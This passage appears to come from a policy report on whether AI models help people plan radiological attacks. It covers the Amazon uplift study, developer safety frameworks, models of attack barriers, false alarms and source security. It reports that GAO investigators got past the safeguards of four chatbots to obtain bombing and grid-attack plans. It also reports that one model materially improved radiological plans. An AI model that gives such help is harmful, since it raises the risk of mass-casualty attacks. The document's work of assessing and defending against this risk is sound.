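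Gupta and colleagues left out people with no training because they thought such people could not act on a model's instructions. They left out experts because experts can already plan an attack without help. The results therefore apply to people with a little relevant knowledge, not to complete beginners or to nuclear scientists such as Gu Jiming.

Each participant wrote an attack plan for a fictional scenario. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, the goal was at least 100 casualties. The nuclear scenario involved stealing and smuggling material, not building a weapon. The table shows how the three groups worked.

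| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) | People in the radiological part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan using a search engine | Revised it with the AI model | 43 |
| Control only | Wrote a plan using a search engine | Did not take part | 42 |
| Model only | Wrote a plan with the AI model | Did not take part | 35 |

The researchers compared the 35 plans from the model-only group with the 85 first-day plans from the other two groups to see whether the model helps people write a plan from scratch. They also compared the 43 revised plans with the same people's first versions to see whether the model helps people improve an existing plan.

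Sixty-seven experts rated the plans. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or policing read each plan, and the researchers brought in another expert when two ratings were far apart. The technical experts judged whether each stage was accurate and complete, and how likely it was to work. The terrorism and policing specialists judged whether the plotter could carry out the practical side without being caught. Both groups also estimated the chance that the whole plan would succeed.

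The experts did not know who had used the AI model, and staff removed any remarks in the plans that would have revealed this. Otherwise, an expert who expected AI to be dangerous might have given higher scores to plans written with its help.

### What counted as material uplift

A difference between two groups can be due to chance or too small to matter, so Gupta and colleagues required a gain to be statistically significant and to cover at least 10% of the scale. That is one point on a scale from 0 to 10, or ten percentage points on a percentage scale.

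They also made the significance test stricter because they were comparing so many scores. If a model made no difference at all, 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The standard correction, which they used, is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each one would have to meet a threshold of 0.25%.

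This protects against false alarms but makes a real gain easier to miss. Suppose experts' scores for the accuracy of radiological plans typically varied by 2 points either side of the average. With 35 plans in one group and 85 in the other, the gap between the averages would have to be about 1.2 points to pass the test. The test would miss a true gain of one point about 70% of the time. The other three weapon types had groups of similar size, so the model may have given some help there despite the lack of material uplift.

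A model counted as giving material uplift if it improved at least one score for one stage of the attack, in both new and revised plans. It could therefore meet this standard while barely changing the chance that the whole attack would work.

The size of any uplift also depends on what researchers compare the model with. Gupta and colleagues used a traditional search engine. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for biological and chemical weapons, while Meta's baseline includes existing AI models. Suppose plans score 4 out of 10 with a search engine, 5.5 with an AI model already on the market and 6 with a new one. The new model's uplift is 2 points over the search engine but only half a point over the existing model. The 2-point figure is better for judging how much AI as a whole has changed the risk, and the half-point figure is better for judging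 what one more release would add.

### Results for the four weapon types

Besides measuring uplift, the researchers checked whether the model could explain things as well as an expert, and whether the finished plans were reliable enough to worry about. To assess reliability, they compared the experts' estimates with how often past plots had succeeded.

| Weapon type | Material uplift? | Model's instruction rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of delivery with the model | Threshold from past cases |
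|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear (theft and smuggling) | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The model's instruction was about as good for chemical weapons as for radiological ones, but only the radiological plans improved enough to pass. Tests that grade only a model's answers can therefore be misleading about how much those answers improve people's plans.

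Another of the study's measures was too easy to pass. It counted a conversation as technical instruction if a single reply contained one word such as "steps" and one such as "gram", so a bread recipe could pass. At least 96% of cases passed for every weapon type, so the measure could not separate a dangerous model from a harmless one.

### What the 23% means

Technical experts estimated, on average, that a radiological plan written or revised with the model had a 23% chance of delivering the weapon. Terrorism and policing specialists put the chance at 25%, and the researchers used the lower figure.

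The 23% average covers only plans that people made with the model, so it does not measure the model's uplift. Gupta and colleagues do not give the matching average for plans made without it. If that average were 15%, the model would have added 8 percentage points, but the plans made without it would also have been well above the 7% threshold. An average above the threshold shows that experts took the plans seriously, but it does not show that AI was the reason.

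The threshold is also imprecise, because it comes from only three uses in 42 plots. True rates up to 19.5% are plausible, since at that rate there would still be about a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer uses. The experts' 23% is just above that range, so the small number of past cases does not by itself explain the difference.

A bigger problem is that the two percentages measure different things. The 42 plots include some that never went beyond a discussion, while every participant in the study produced a written plan. If only 14 of the 42 real plots had a complete plan, the three successes would be 21% of those, almost the same as the experts' estimate. The whole gap between 7% and 23% could come from comparing finished plans with plots at every stage.

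Differences between the thresholds also affect which weapon types look dangerous. The chemical threshold is 55% because many past chemical attacks were crude and easy to carry out. All four weapon types would have met the 7% threshold used for radiological weapons. The radiological plans still got the highest ratings, but the pass/fail results make the gap between them and the others look larger than it is.

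The experts were also estimating something that nobody could check. No participant tried to carry out a plan, for obvious reasons. When experts rated a single stage, they had to assume that all the earlier ones had succeeded, so a plan could get a high score for a late stage even if the plotter would never have got that far. They were supposed to take every stage into account when they estimated the chance for the whole plan. If a plan had four stages and each had a 70% chance of working once the previous one had succeeded, the overall chance would be:

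0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 24%

If the chance of getting a radioactive source were 5% instead of 70%, the result would be less than 2% instead of 23%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the experts judged that chance correctly. Small groups have usually failed at getting a source.

Experts put the average chance of a radiological plan reaching its goal at 21%, only slightly below the 23% for delivery, so they apparently thought that nearly every delivered attack would succeed. This need not conflict with the view that a dirty bomb's radiation would kill few people. Experts judged whether a plan would have roughly the intended consequences, for which the instructions gave "casualties or disruption" as examples, and casualties need not be deaths. The study also counted any device or material that harms people through radiation or contamination as a radiological weapon. The 21% is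 therefore not an estimate of how likely a dirty bomb is to kill 100 people.

### New plans and revised plans

The researchers' rule for material uplift requires gains in both new and revised plans. They report that the radiological part met this rule, but the only significant gains they describe are in the technical scores of new radiological plans. Their recommendations call for investigating why the model helped people create radiological plans and don't mention revision. In a table comparing their work with earlier studies, they describe the radiological result as "slightly above" the threshold.

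The technical experts' average estimates for delivery show a similar pattern. They gave new plans written with the model a 28% chance and revised plans 17%, although people had spent ten hours in total on the revised plans and six on the new ones. The revised plans may have scored lower because people kept the mistakes in their earlier plans instead of starting again. The specialists in terrorism and policing rated revised plans higher, at 28% compared with 21% for new ones, so the model may have helped with different things at different times.

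The test of revised plans also has a flaw that should have made gains easier to find. Everyone who spent the extra four hours revising a plan had the model, so any improvement could have come from the extra time. A fourth group that revised with only a search engine would have separated the model's effect from that of the extra time.

The best-supported conclusion is that the model helped people with some knowledge of radiation write technically better plans from scratch. The evidence that it helped them improve existing plans is weaker. A plotter who already has a plan might therefore gain less from a model than someone starting from nothing, but one study of one model is not enough to establish this.

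### From better plans to practical success

Gains on computer-based problems may not carry over to practical work. The best evidence comes from two biology studies that Gupta and colleagues summarise. *LLM novice uplift on dual-use, in silico biology tasks* (2026) reports that, among 57 novices working on computer-based problems, those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. *Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology* (2026) covers 153 novices who did practical laboratory work. AI made no statistically significant difference to the main result, although it helped modestly with some intermediate steps.

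The studies used different tasks and people, so their results are only roughly comparable. The difference between them is still a good reason not to assume that a better plan makes an attack correspondingly more likely to succeed. Nobody can ethically run an equivalent test with a dirty bomb, but researchers could study harmless skills that some of the work requires.

The time limit could have made the uplift in the Amazon study look larger or smaller than it would be in practice. Someone with months to prepare might use a search engine to find most of what the model supplied in six hours, but could also spend those months asking the model to correct mistakes. The researchers told the experts not to mark a plan down for being brief if they were fairly sure the writer could have filled in the details. This partly allows for the short time, but it makes the experts guess what the writer could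 have added.

The negative results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons apply to one model, and a newer one might produce different results. OpenAI also treats the result of any one-time test as a lower limit on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it.

### Whether safeguards hold

After the first test, Amazon trained the model further to address the kinds of help that had caused concern, and updated its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded their thresholds in a follow-up test using the same method. Developers should follow this sequence, and publishing a bad initial result makes the study more credible. However, Gupta and colleagues do not give the retest's scores or say how many people took part.

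Those details matter because the researchers' overall definition of uplift requires a model to exceed every threshold, so a model can fall short by missing just one. The radiological plans might have become much less likely to work, or one score might have dropped just below its threshold. It would also help to know whether anyone in the retest tried to get around the safeguards, as a determined plotter would.

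GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how investigators sought help with attacks from four widely used platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two produced information for a bombing and the other two produced information for an attack on the electricity grid, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards on all four platforms reacted but failed to stop the investigators.

None of the GAO tests involved radioactive material. A bombing plan covers at most the conventional part of a dirty bomb, so the tests provide no evidence that these platforms would help someone get or use a radioactive source. They do bear on how well the platforms' safeguards work in general, and preventing radiological misuse also depends on those safeguards.

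The investigators tested each platform only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), but four failures out of four are hard to dismiss as bad luck. If each platform had had an even chance of stopping the investigators, all four would have failed only one time in 16. The companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the spring tests. Repeating the tests would show how much the changes helped.

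The GAO tests are much weaker as a measure of uplift. GAO says AI assembled existing information into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. But in its summary of its method, GAO mentions no group that tried to write the same plans without AI. The time saving is plausible, but the tests did not measure it the way the Amazon study measured plan quality.

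The Amazon study suggests that a model can improve a radiological plan when it does not refuse, and the GAO tests show that people could get released products to help with other kinds of attack. Nobody has published a test of whether someone could get useful help with a dirty bomb from one of today's products.

### How AI developers treat radiological risk

Most large AI developers publish a document that sets out which dangerous abilities they look for in their models and what they will do if they find them. These documents differ widely in how they treat radiological weapons. Amazon's and Google DeepMind's cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Gupta and colleagues. The documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, concentrate on biological and chemical weapons.

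| Document | Harm it is meant to prevent | Treatment of radiological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A subject for research, with no set threshold |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Included as a risk, but the upper levels cover only biological and chemical threats |
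| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, February 2026 | Catastrophic harm, with no single figure | Not named in the table of thresholds |

OpenAI used to give radiological weapons more attention. An early version of its framework tracked them along with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Before releasing its o1 model in 2024, OpenAI had nine specialists question a version not trained to refuse, to see how much it could help with radiological and nuclear weapons.

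OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked abilities to its research topics. The company measures tracked abilities whenever it releases a major new model, and must have safeguards ready if a model crosses a threshold. For research topics, it promises to work out how an attack might happen and how to test for it. OpenAI says it still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about building weapons, and would strengthen its safeguards if a model could meaningfully help someone create a radiological threat.

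Nearly all the reasons OpenAI gave for the change are about nuclear weapons. Much of the knowledge needed to build one is classified, a private company cannot study the subject fully without access to that knowledge, and fissile material is hard to get. OpenAI called radiological weapons a "related but distinct" risk and gave nuclear weapons priority because they could do much more harm.

These reasons apply poorly to a dirty bomb, which needs no fissile material or secret weapon design. The Amazon study shows that researchers can measure radiological uplift, however imperfectly, without classified information. A better argument, which OpenAI did not make explicitly, is that most dirty bombs would fall below its definition of severe harm. The radiation would probably kill few people, and Sandia estimates the cost at $24 billion to $30 billion, well short of the hundreds of billions in that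 definition. Only the more extreme economic scenarios, such as closing a large commercial site for a year, come close.

That argument fails under OpenAI's other document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. It sets the threshold at $1 billion, and Sandia's estimates are at least 24 times as high. The document accordingly covers radiological attacks. But a model reaches the second of its three levels for these weapons only by helping novices create known biological or chemical threats, and the third level refers to biological threats and new dangers of similar severity. OpenAI says it will continue to research radiological threats, but it doesn't say how much help with them from a model would be too much.

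Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its thresholds for weapons cover models that could significantly help people make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The table lists the February version, which Anthropic updated in May. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the company's work with the NNSA on a system that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear topics. That work is about the spread of nuclear weapons, so it doesn't count as a test of help with dirty bombs.

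Outside researchers have often made the same choice. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, considers how AI might contribute to cyber, biological or chemical terrorism, and its summary does not mention radiological attacks. This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent the most deaths, because a biological attack could spread from person to person, while contamination from a dirty bomb becomes more dilute as it spreads. The main reason to include dirty bombs is the economic damage they could cause, which is also GAO's main argument in its dispute with the NRC over source security.

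Several leading AI developers have also worked on nuclear security through the Frontier Model Forum, which represents them. Its *Research Update* (2026) reports on workshops where nuclear experts concluded that an attacker's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, not learning how to use it. Testing the defences around that material might therefore make more sense than testing AI models.

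The Forum's workshops covered the sabotage of nuclear facilities and material that could be used in a nuclear bomb, but not the radioactive sources in hospitals and factories that matter most for dirty bombs. Getting a source is also a major obstacle to making a dirty bomb, so part of the argument still applies. But hospitals are much easier to enter than nuclear plants, and owners have lost dangerous sources many times. Developers therefore cannot assume that physical security will offset a model's help as reliably as it might with a nuclear weapon.

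The Amazon study took hundreds of participants and dozens of experts, so testing every new model on that scale would be expensive. It would be cheaper for specialists to question each model first, as OpenAI's specialists did with o1, and for developers to run a controlled study only if the answers looked worrying. A developer that did neither could unknowingly release a model with the same radiological uplift that Amazon found.

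## Which barriers stop an attack, and whether AI lowers them

A better plan makes an attack more likely only if the plotter can also get past the other barriers. Past cases suggest there are five: motive, access to a strong source, safe handling, technical skill and avoiding detection. Information can lower some of these much more than others. AI's overall effect depends on how the barriers combine, and two simple models of this produce very different results.

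### What information can change

| Barrier | How information could lower it | What would still stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | By convincing someone that an attack would work | A preference for guns and explosives |
| Access to a strong source | By helping with planning | Locks, guards, licence checks and the removal of sources |
| Safe handling | By explaining the danger | The radiation itself |
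| Technical skill | By explaining principles and correcting mistakes | Lack of practice |
| Avoiding detection | By answering questions a plotter would otherwise ask other people | Police, informants and radiation detectors |

Motive matters most for those who could already overcome the other barriers. In November 2026, news organisations reported an alleged Iranian plot to use a dirty bomb. The White House said the threat was not "credible", according to *What to Know About the Threat of a ‘Dirty Bomb’* (Jeyaretnam, 2026). Whether or not the reports were true, a government with a nuclear industry has its own scientists and radioactive material. It would hold back mainly because it saw no advantage in an attack or feared retaliation, and a chatbot would do little to change either.

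Access depends mostly, but not entirely, on physical control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) summarises workshops that the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held with nuclear security experts and AI developers. The experts expected AI to help attackers most with choosing a target and planning, because a model can quickly combine scattered public information. They thought attackers would probably still need to get inside the highest-risk facilities. Some were unsure how much the newest AI models add, since earlier ones could already sift large amounts of data. The workshops covered nuclear material and facilities, but Case Lackner and Kara note that the same question arises wherever strong radioactive sources are kept.

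### Two models of the same plotters

Suppose 400 of 1,000 plotters could write a workable plan and 50 could get a strong source. With AI's help, 600 could write a workable plan. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the other barriers for simplicity.

In the independent-steps model, being able to plan has nothing to do with being able to get a source. The number of plotters who can do both is:

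without AI: 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 20

with AI: 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 30

The total rises by half. It would also rise by half if only five of the 1,000 could get a source, but only from two plotters to three. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models cyberattacks by multiplying the chances of successive steps in this way.

In the binding-barrier model, access to a source is the binding barrier. The 50 people who can get a source are all among the 400 who could already plan an attack. They might be specialists who work with radiation. AI helps another 200 people write a plan, but none of them can get a source, so the number who can do both stays at 50.

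The choice between the models therefore depends on whether the people who can get a source already know enough to use it. The Texas father and the Chinese nuclear scientist Gu Jiming, who each irradiated someone, did know enough, so their cases fit the binding-barrier model. Islamic State may be an exception. It left the cobalt in Mosul alone, and one guess is that its members did not know what the machines contained. If so, the group had a source but lacked information, and an AI model could make a difference in that situation. The binding-barrier model seems more accurate for small plots, and the independent-steps model for armed groups that capture hospitals and universities.

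Both models leave out ways in which AI could do more. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) points out that attackers may hardly ever fail at preparation, but that how well they prepare affects their chances later. Suppose that handling the source safely is a third step, and that better planning raises the chance of managing it from 0.5 to 0.6. The independent-steps model then gives:

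without AI: 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 10

with AI: 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 18

That is an increase of 80% instead of 50%.

AI could also weaken the binding barrier itself by giving plotters a second way to get past it. Anterola and colleagues combine alternative routes with the formula:

chance of access = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the original route has a 5% chance of success (p) and AI opens another with a 2% chance (q), the overall chance of access rises to about 6.9%, an increase of more than a third. Whether AI could open such a route to radioactive sources is unknown, because the Amazon study tested only written plans.

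### Is a dirty bomb too simple for AI to matter?

People in Goiânia contaminated a neighbourhood without knowing what the powder was, which partly supports the argument that dirty bombs are too simple for AI to make much difference. But planning an attack seems to be harder. In the Amazon study, experts rated the technical side of plans written with an AI model materially higher than that of plans written with only a search engine. Plotters can also be badly wrong about the technical side, as José Padilla was when he took a plan for a nuclear bomb from the internet to al-Qaeda.

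The conclusion that AI adds little could still be correct for a different reason. If access to radioactive material is what limits attackers, AI makes little difference even if planning is hard.

The opposite argument is that a small gain matters more where little skill is needed. A little help still leaves someone very far from having a nuclear weapon, but it might be all that a dirty bomb plotter lacks. The independent-steps model partly supports this. The table shows the effect of raising the probability of planning success from 0.4 to 0.6 when the remaining steps are easy, hard or extremely hard.

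| Combined chance of all the other steps | Success before | Success after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| 5% | 2% | 3% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.02 |

The gain is 50% in every row, but in absolute terms it is 500 times as large in the top row as in the bottom. A small improvement in planning therefore matters most when everything else is easy. A dirty bomb takes less skill to make than a nuclear weapon, but it still needs a strong radioactive source. Glendon Crawford had some of the right skills but failed because he had to ask strangers for help.

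The argument works better for ordinary bombings, where the materials are much easier to get. Five days before an explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger asked ChatGPT about explosives and where to buy supplies, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026). Officials said it was the first time someone had used ChatGPT to build a bomb on American soil. But the case doesn't show how much difference the chatbot made, because Livelsberger was a special forces soldier and might have managed with a search engine.

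### Those who worry more about guns and explosives

Ryan Brobst, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* that AI companies focus too much on weapons of mass destruction. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, so Brobst expects those to be the main weapons in AI-assisted attacks. He says incompetence and poor logistics are major reasons terrorist attacks fail, and that AI can help attackers overcome both.

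Brobst compares the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, with the much less deadly 2013 Boston Marathon attack to show how much knowledge matters. He attributes the difference largely to better information. This overstates the role of information, because the Oklahoma City bombers had military training and used a far larger bomb. His broader point about likelihood is sound and fits the record of plotters who considered using radiation but turned to explosives.

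Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that AI companies focus too much on one person starting a pandemic and too little on states, organised groups and other weapons. Testing whether a model can help make a virus reveals little about whether it can help make explosives or chemical weapons, because the technical steps are different. The same reasoning applies to radiological weapons, especially since the Amazon study found material uplift for them but not for biological weapons.

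These arguments are about where to put limited effort, and even if they are right, AI may still affect the risk of a dirty bomb. Better safeguards against AI help with explosives would also make part of a dirty bomb attack harder to plan.

### What officials and nuclear experts have concluded

In a June 2024 report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) warned of attackers' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). Its recommendations were mainly about chemistry and biology. They included keeping sensitive data out of the public material that developers use to train models, and overseeing laboratories that customers control remotely more closely, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details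 AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). Remote laboratories could let someone get around a physical barrier in biology, but nothing comparable would supply a radioactive source.

Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the DHS office responsible for the report, explained its emphasis on chemical and biological threats in an interview with Nover (*How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*). She said that AI was further along in chemistry and biology, and that the Energy Department was writing a separate, classified report on radiological and nuclear threats. The DHS report's lack of attention to dirty bombs is therefore not evidence that officials thought AI made no difference to that threat.

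Callahan also said that studying AI had left her less worried, partly because "the physical creation of these threats remains hard" and partly because AI was at an early stage. AI models have improved a lot since 2024, so the second reason is out of date. The first still applies to a dirty bomb, because an AI model cannot supply the radioactive source.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) describes AI as a possible "accelerant" of existing threats to nuclear facilities, more than a source of new ones. It lists three AI abilities that might weaken security: combining information to find weaknesses, planning complex attacks, and deceiving staff. Because it treats access to material as the main bottleneck, it suggests making security at nuclear sites the first priority.

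The Vienna Center reached a similar conclusion. Case Lackner and Kara say that most of the responsibility will fall on the people who protect nuclear sites, because AI developers cannot foresee every misuse and attackers can easily disable the safeguards on downloadable models. The two organisations' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they ran the workshops together and the Forum, which paid for them, represents AI companies that have an interest in making others responsible. Their reasoning about access is still convincing for nuclear material, but less so for hospitals.

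### More attempts

AI might affect how many people try an attack as well as how many succeed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore counts the number of attackers and how often each one tries separately from their chance of success. Anterola and colleagues use a simpler version:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose there is one serious attempt a year worldwide, with a 1% chance of success. If a successful attack would cost $30 billion, the top of Sandia National Laboratories' estimated range, the expected harm is $300 million a year. If AI raised the chance of success to 1.5% and doubled the number of attempts, the expected harm would triple to $900 million a year.

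But the people whom AI encouraged to try might be much less capable than those who would have tried anyway. If the extra attempt had only a 0.1% chance of success, the total would be:

(1.5% + 0.1%) × $30 billion = $480 million

Most of the increase, $150 million of the $180 million, would then come from helping existing plotters. The newcomers could still cause false alarms, use up police time or hurt themselves.

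Violent extremists are known to use AI. Brobst reports that Islamic State has given its supporters a guide to AI tools, and that its members have asked AI for help with bombs. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) describes a study suggesting that about a third of chatbots might help plan an attack if asked in the right way. An increase in radiological attempts is only conjecture. No publicly known radiological plot has been traced to help from AI, although a plot begun this year might not come to light for some time.

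### False alarms without any radioactive material

False reports of contamination and AI-made images of war are both well documented. The idea that someone will combine them to close part of a city is still conjecture.

In May 2026, after a forest fire near the Chornobyl nuclear plant in Ukraine, social media posts claimed that smoke was turning into a radioactive cloud that Ukraine was using against EU countries. Radiation levels were normal, according to StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking organisation. Russian news outlets also claimed that a Ukrainian uranium plant might be collecting material for a dirty bomb. StopFake traced that story to a public contract to test four old industrial radioactive sources for leaks. There is no sign that AI produced either claim, and people can invent such stories without it.

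AI makes convincing fake pictures easier to make. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that fake footage of the 2026 war with Iran spread widely, and that some of it showed mushroom clouds. The footage exaggerated military damage and didn't depict contamination, but someone could use the same tools to show people in protective suits outside a railway station.

The claimed drone attack on the Israeli embassy in London is the closest real case. But police had also found jars of powder nearby, so the case does not show that a video alone would have been enough to close Kensington Gardens. Police have not said that the group used AI.

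The effect of a false claim depends on how quickly officials can disprove it. Radiation has an advantage here, because a portable detector can find dangerous levels of gamma rays within minutes, whereas an unknown powder may have to go to a laboratory. Alpha emitters such as polonium are harder to rule out. A flood of fakes would still be a problem if there were many places to check. If each check took a team two hours including travel, 60 false reports in a day would take:

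60 × 2 hours = 120 team-hours

Five teams working round the clock could only just keep up, and none would be free for other work. False reports would do the most damage after a real attack, when the teams would already be busy and a fake map of the contaminated area could send people the wrong way.

### Intrusion into source records

AI could help someone break into the computer systems that hold records of radioactive sources. Case Lackner and Kara say that models' ability to write code could help attackers gather sensitive information about nuclear facilities. Anterola and colleagues cite tests in which AI agents made progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. These tests document a general ability to attack networks, but its use against source records is conjecture, and there is no publicly known case.

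A breach could expose confidential information or make the records less reliable, but it would not by itself give anyone a source. Regulators can limit the damage by restricting access to the records and by having inspectors compare them with the sources owners hold. Canadian inspectors already make this comparison. A physical count would reveal a missing source even if someone had altered the database.

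### Refusals and reports to police

AI companies can also make attacks less likely by building models that refuse to help. A plotter who is refused has to search elsewhere, which takes time and may mean approaching people who tell the police, as happened to Crawford. A model that does help could make an attack more likely by letting a plotter avoid some of those conversations, but it could not provide money or a radioactive source.

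Reports of chatbot conversations have reached the police, but it is much less clear that they prevent attacks. In April 2026, French police arrested a man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI had detected the exchange and alerted France, according to Particle.news' *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg*. Police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because the man had only asked an AI questions. In Las Vegas, OpenAI gave Livelsberger's conversations to the police after the explosion.

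A family is suing OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the family alleges that the company knew the attacker was planning violence and "took no steps to act upon this knowledge". No court has ruled on the claim yet.

Companies cannot simply report every worrying conversation, because real plotters are so rare. Suppose that 10 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack. An automatic filter catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the others, about 1,000 people. The share of flagged users who are real plotters is:

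9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

Many of the other users flagged would be students, hospital staff or worried members of the public asking about radiation. Companies therefore need trained people to read the flagged conversations before deciding which to pass on, and users lose some privacy even if the reviewers find nothing wrong.

### Model safeguards compared with removing sources

The table uses the same 1,000 imaginary plotters to compare defences. It starts from the case where AI has raised the number who can plan an attack to 600, and shows how many could both plan one and get a source after each measure. The third row assumes that 30% of plotters get around the safeguards or use a model that has none.

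| Measure | Independent steps | Access is the binding barrier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 50 |
| Safeguards that always work | 20 | 50 |
| Safeguards that 30% of plotters evade | 23 | 50 |
| Halving the chance of getting a source | 15 | 25 |

Perfect AI safeguards can only undo what AI added. They bring the total back to 20 in the independent-steps model and change nothing if access is the barrier that limits attacks. Making radioactive sources harder to get reduces the total in both models. It also works against plotters who never use AI and prevents accidents like the one in Goiânia.

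The last row, however, overstates how much removing sources would help. Removing half of a country's sources would halve the chance of access only if plotters could not turn to the ones that remained. American hospitals have replaced most of their caesium blood irradiators, but most of the country's category 1 and 2 sources contain cobalt-60. Cobalt is harder to spread than caesium, though a hidden cobalt source could still kill people nearby. Guards and tracking have to protect the sources that nobody can replace yet.

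AI safeguards can also address threats that removing irradiators does not, because a developer can train one model to refuse help with ordinary bombs, chemical weapons and fake videos as well as dirty bombs. An update to the safeguards can reach every user of an online service within days, whereas replacing irradiators has taken the United States more than a decade.

That advantage disappears for models that people can download and run themselves. Anterola and colleagues treat releasing such a model as potentially more dangerous than offering public access through a company's service, because users can copy it, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Safeguards are also lost if a developer forgets to include them in its next model, so they are less lasting than a government's removal of a radioactive source.

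AI safeguards should also cost far less than removing radioactive sources. Replacing the caesium irradiators that the United States had in 2018 would cost roughly $454 million on the assumptions used earlier. Large AI developers already train models to refuse help with biological and chemical weapons, so adding radiological ones should cost them comparatively little. That makes safeguards worthwhile even if they prevent few attacks, but a government that relied on them instead of removing sources would neglect the more important barrier, which is the difficulty of getting radioactive material.
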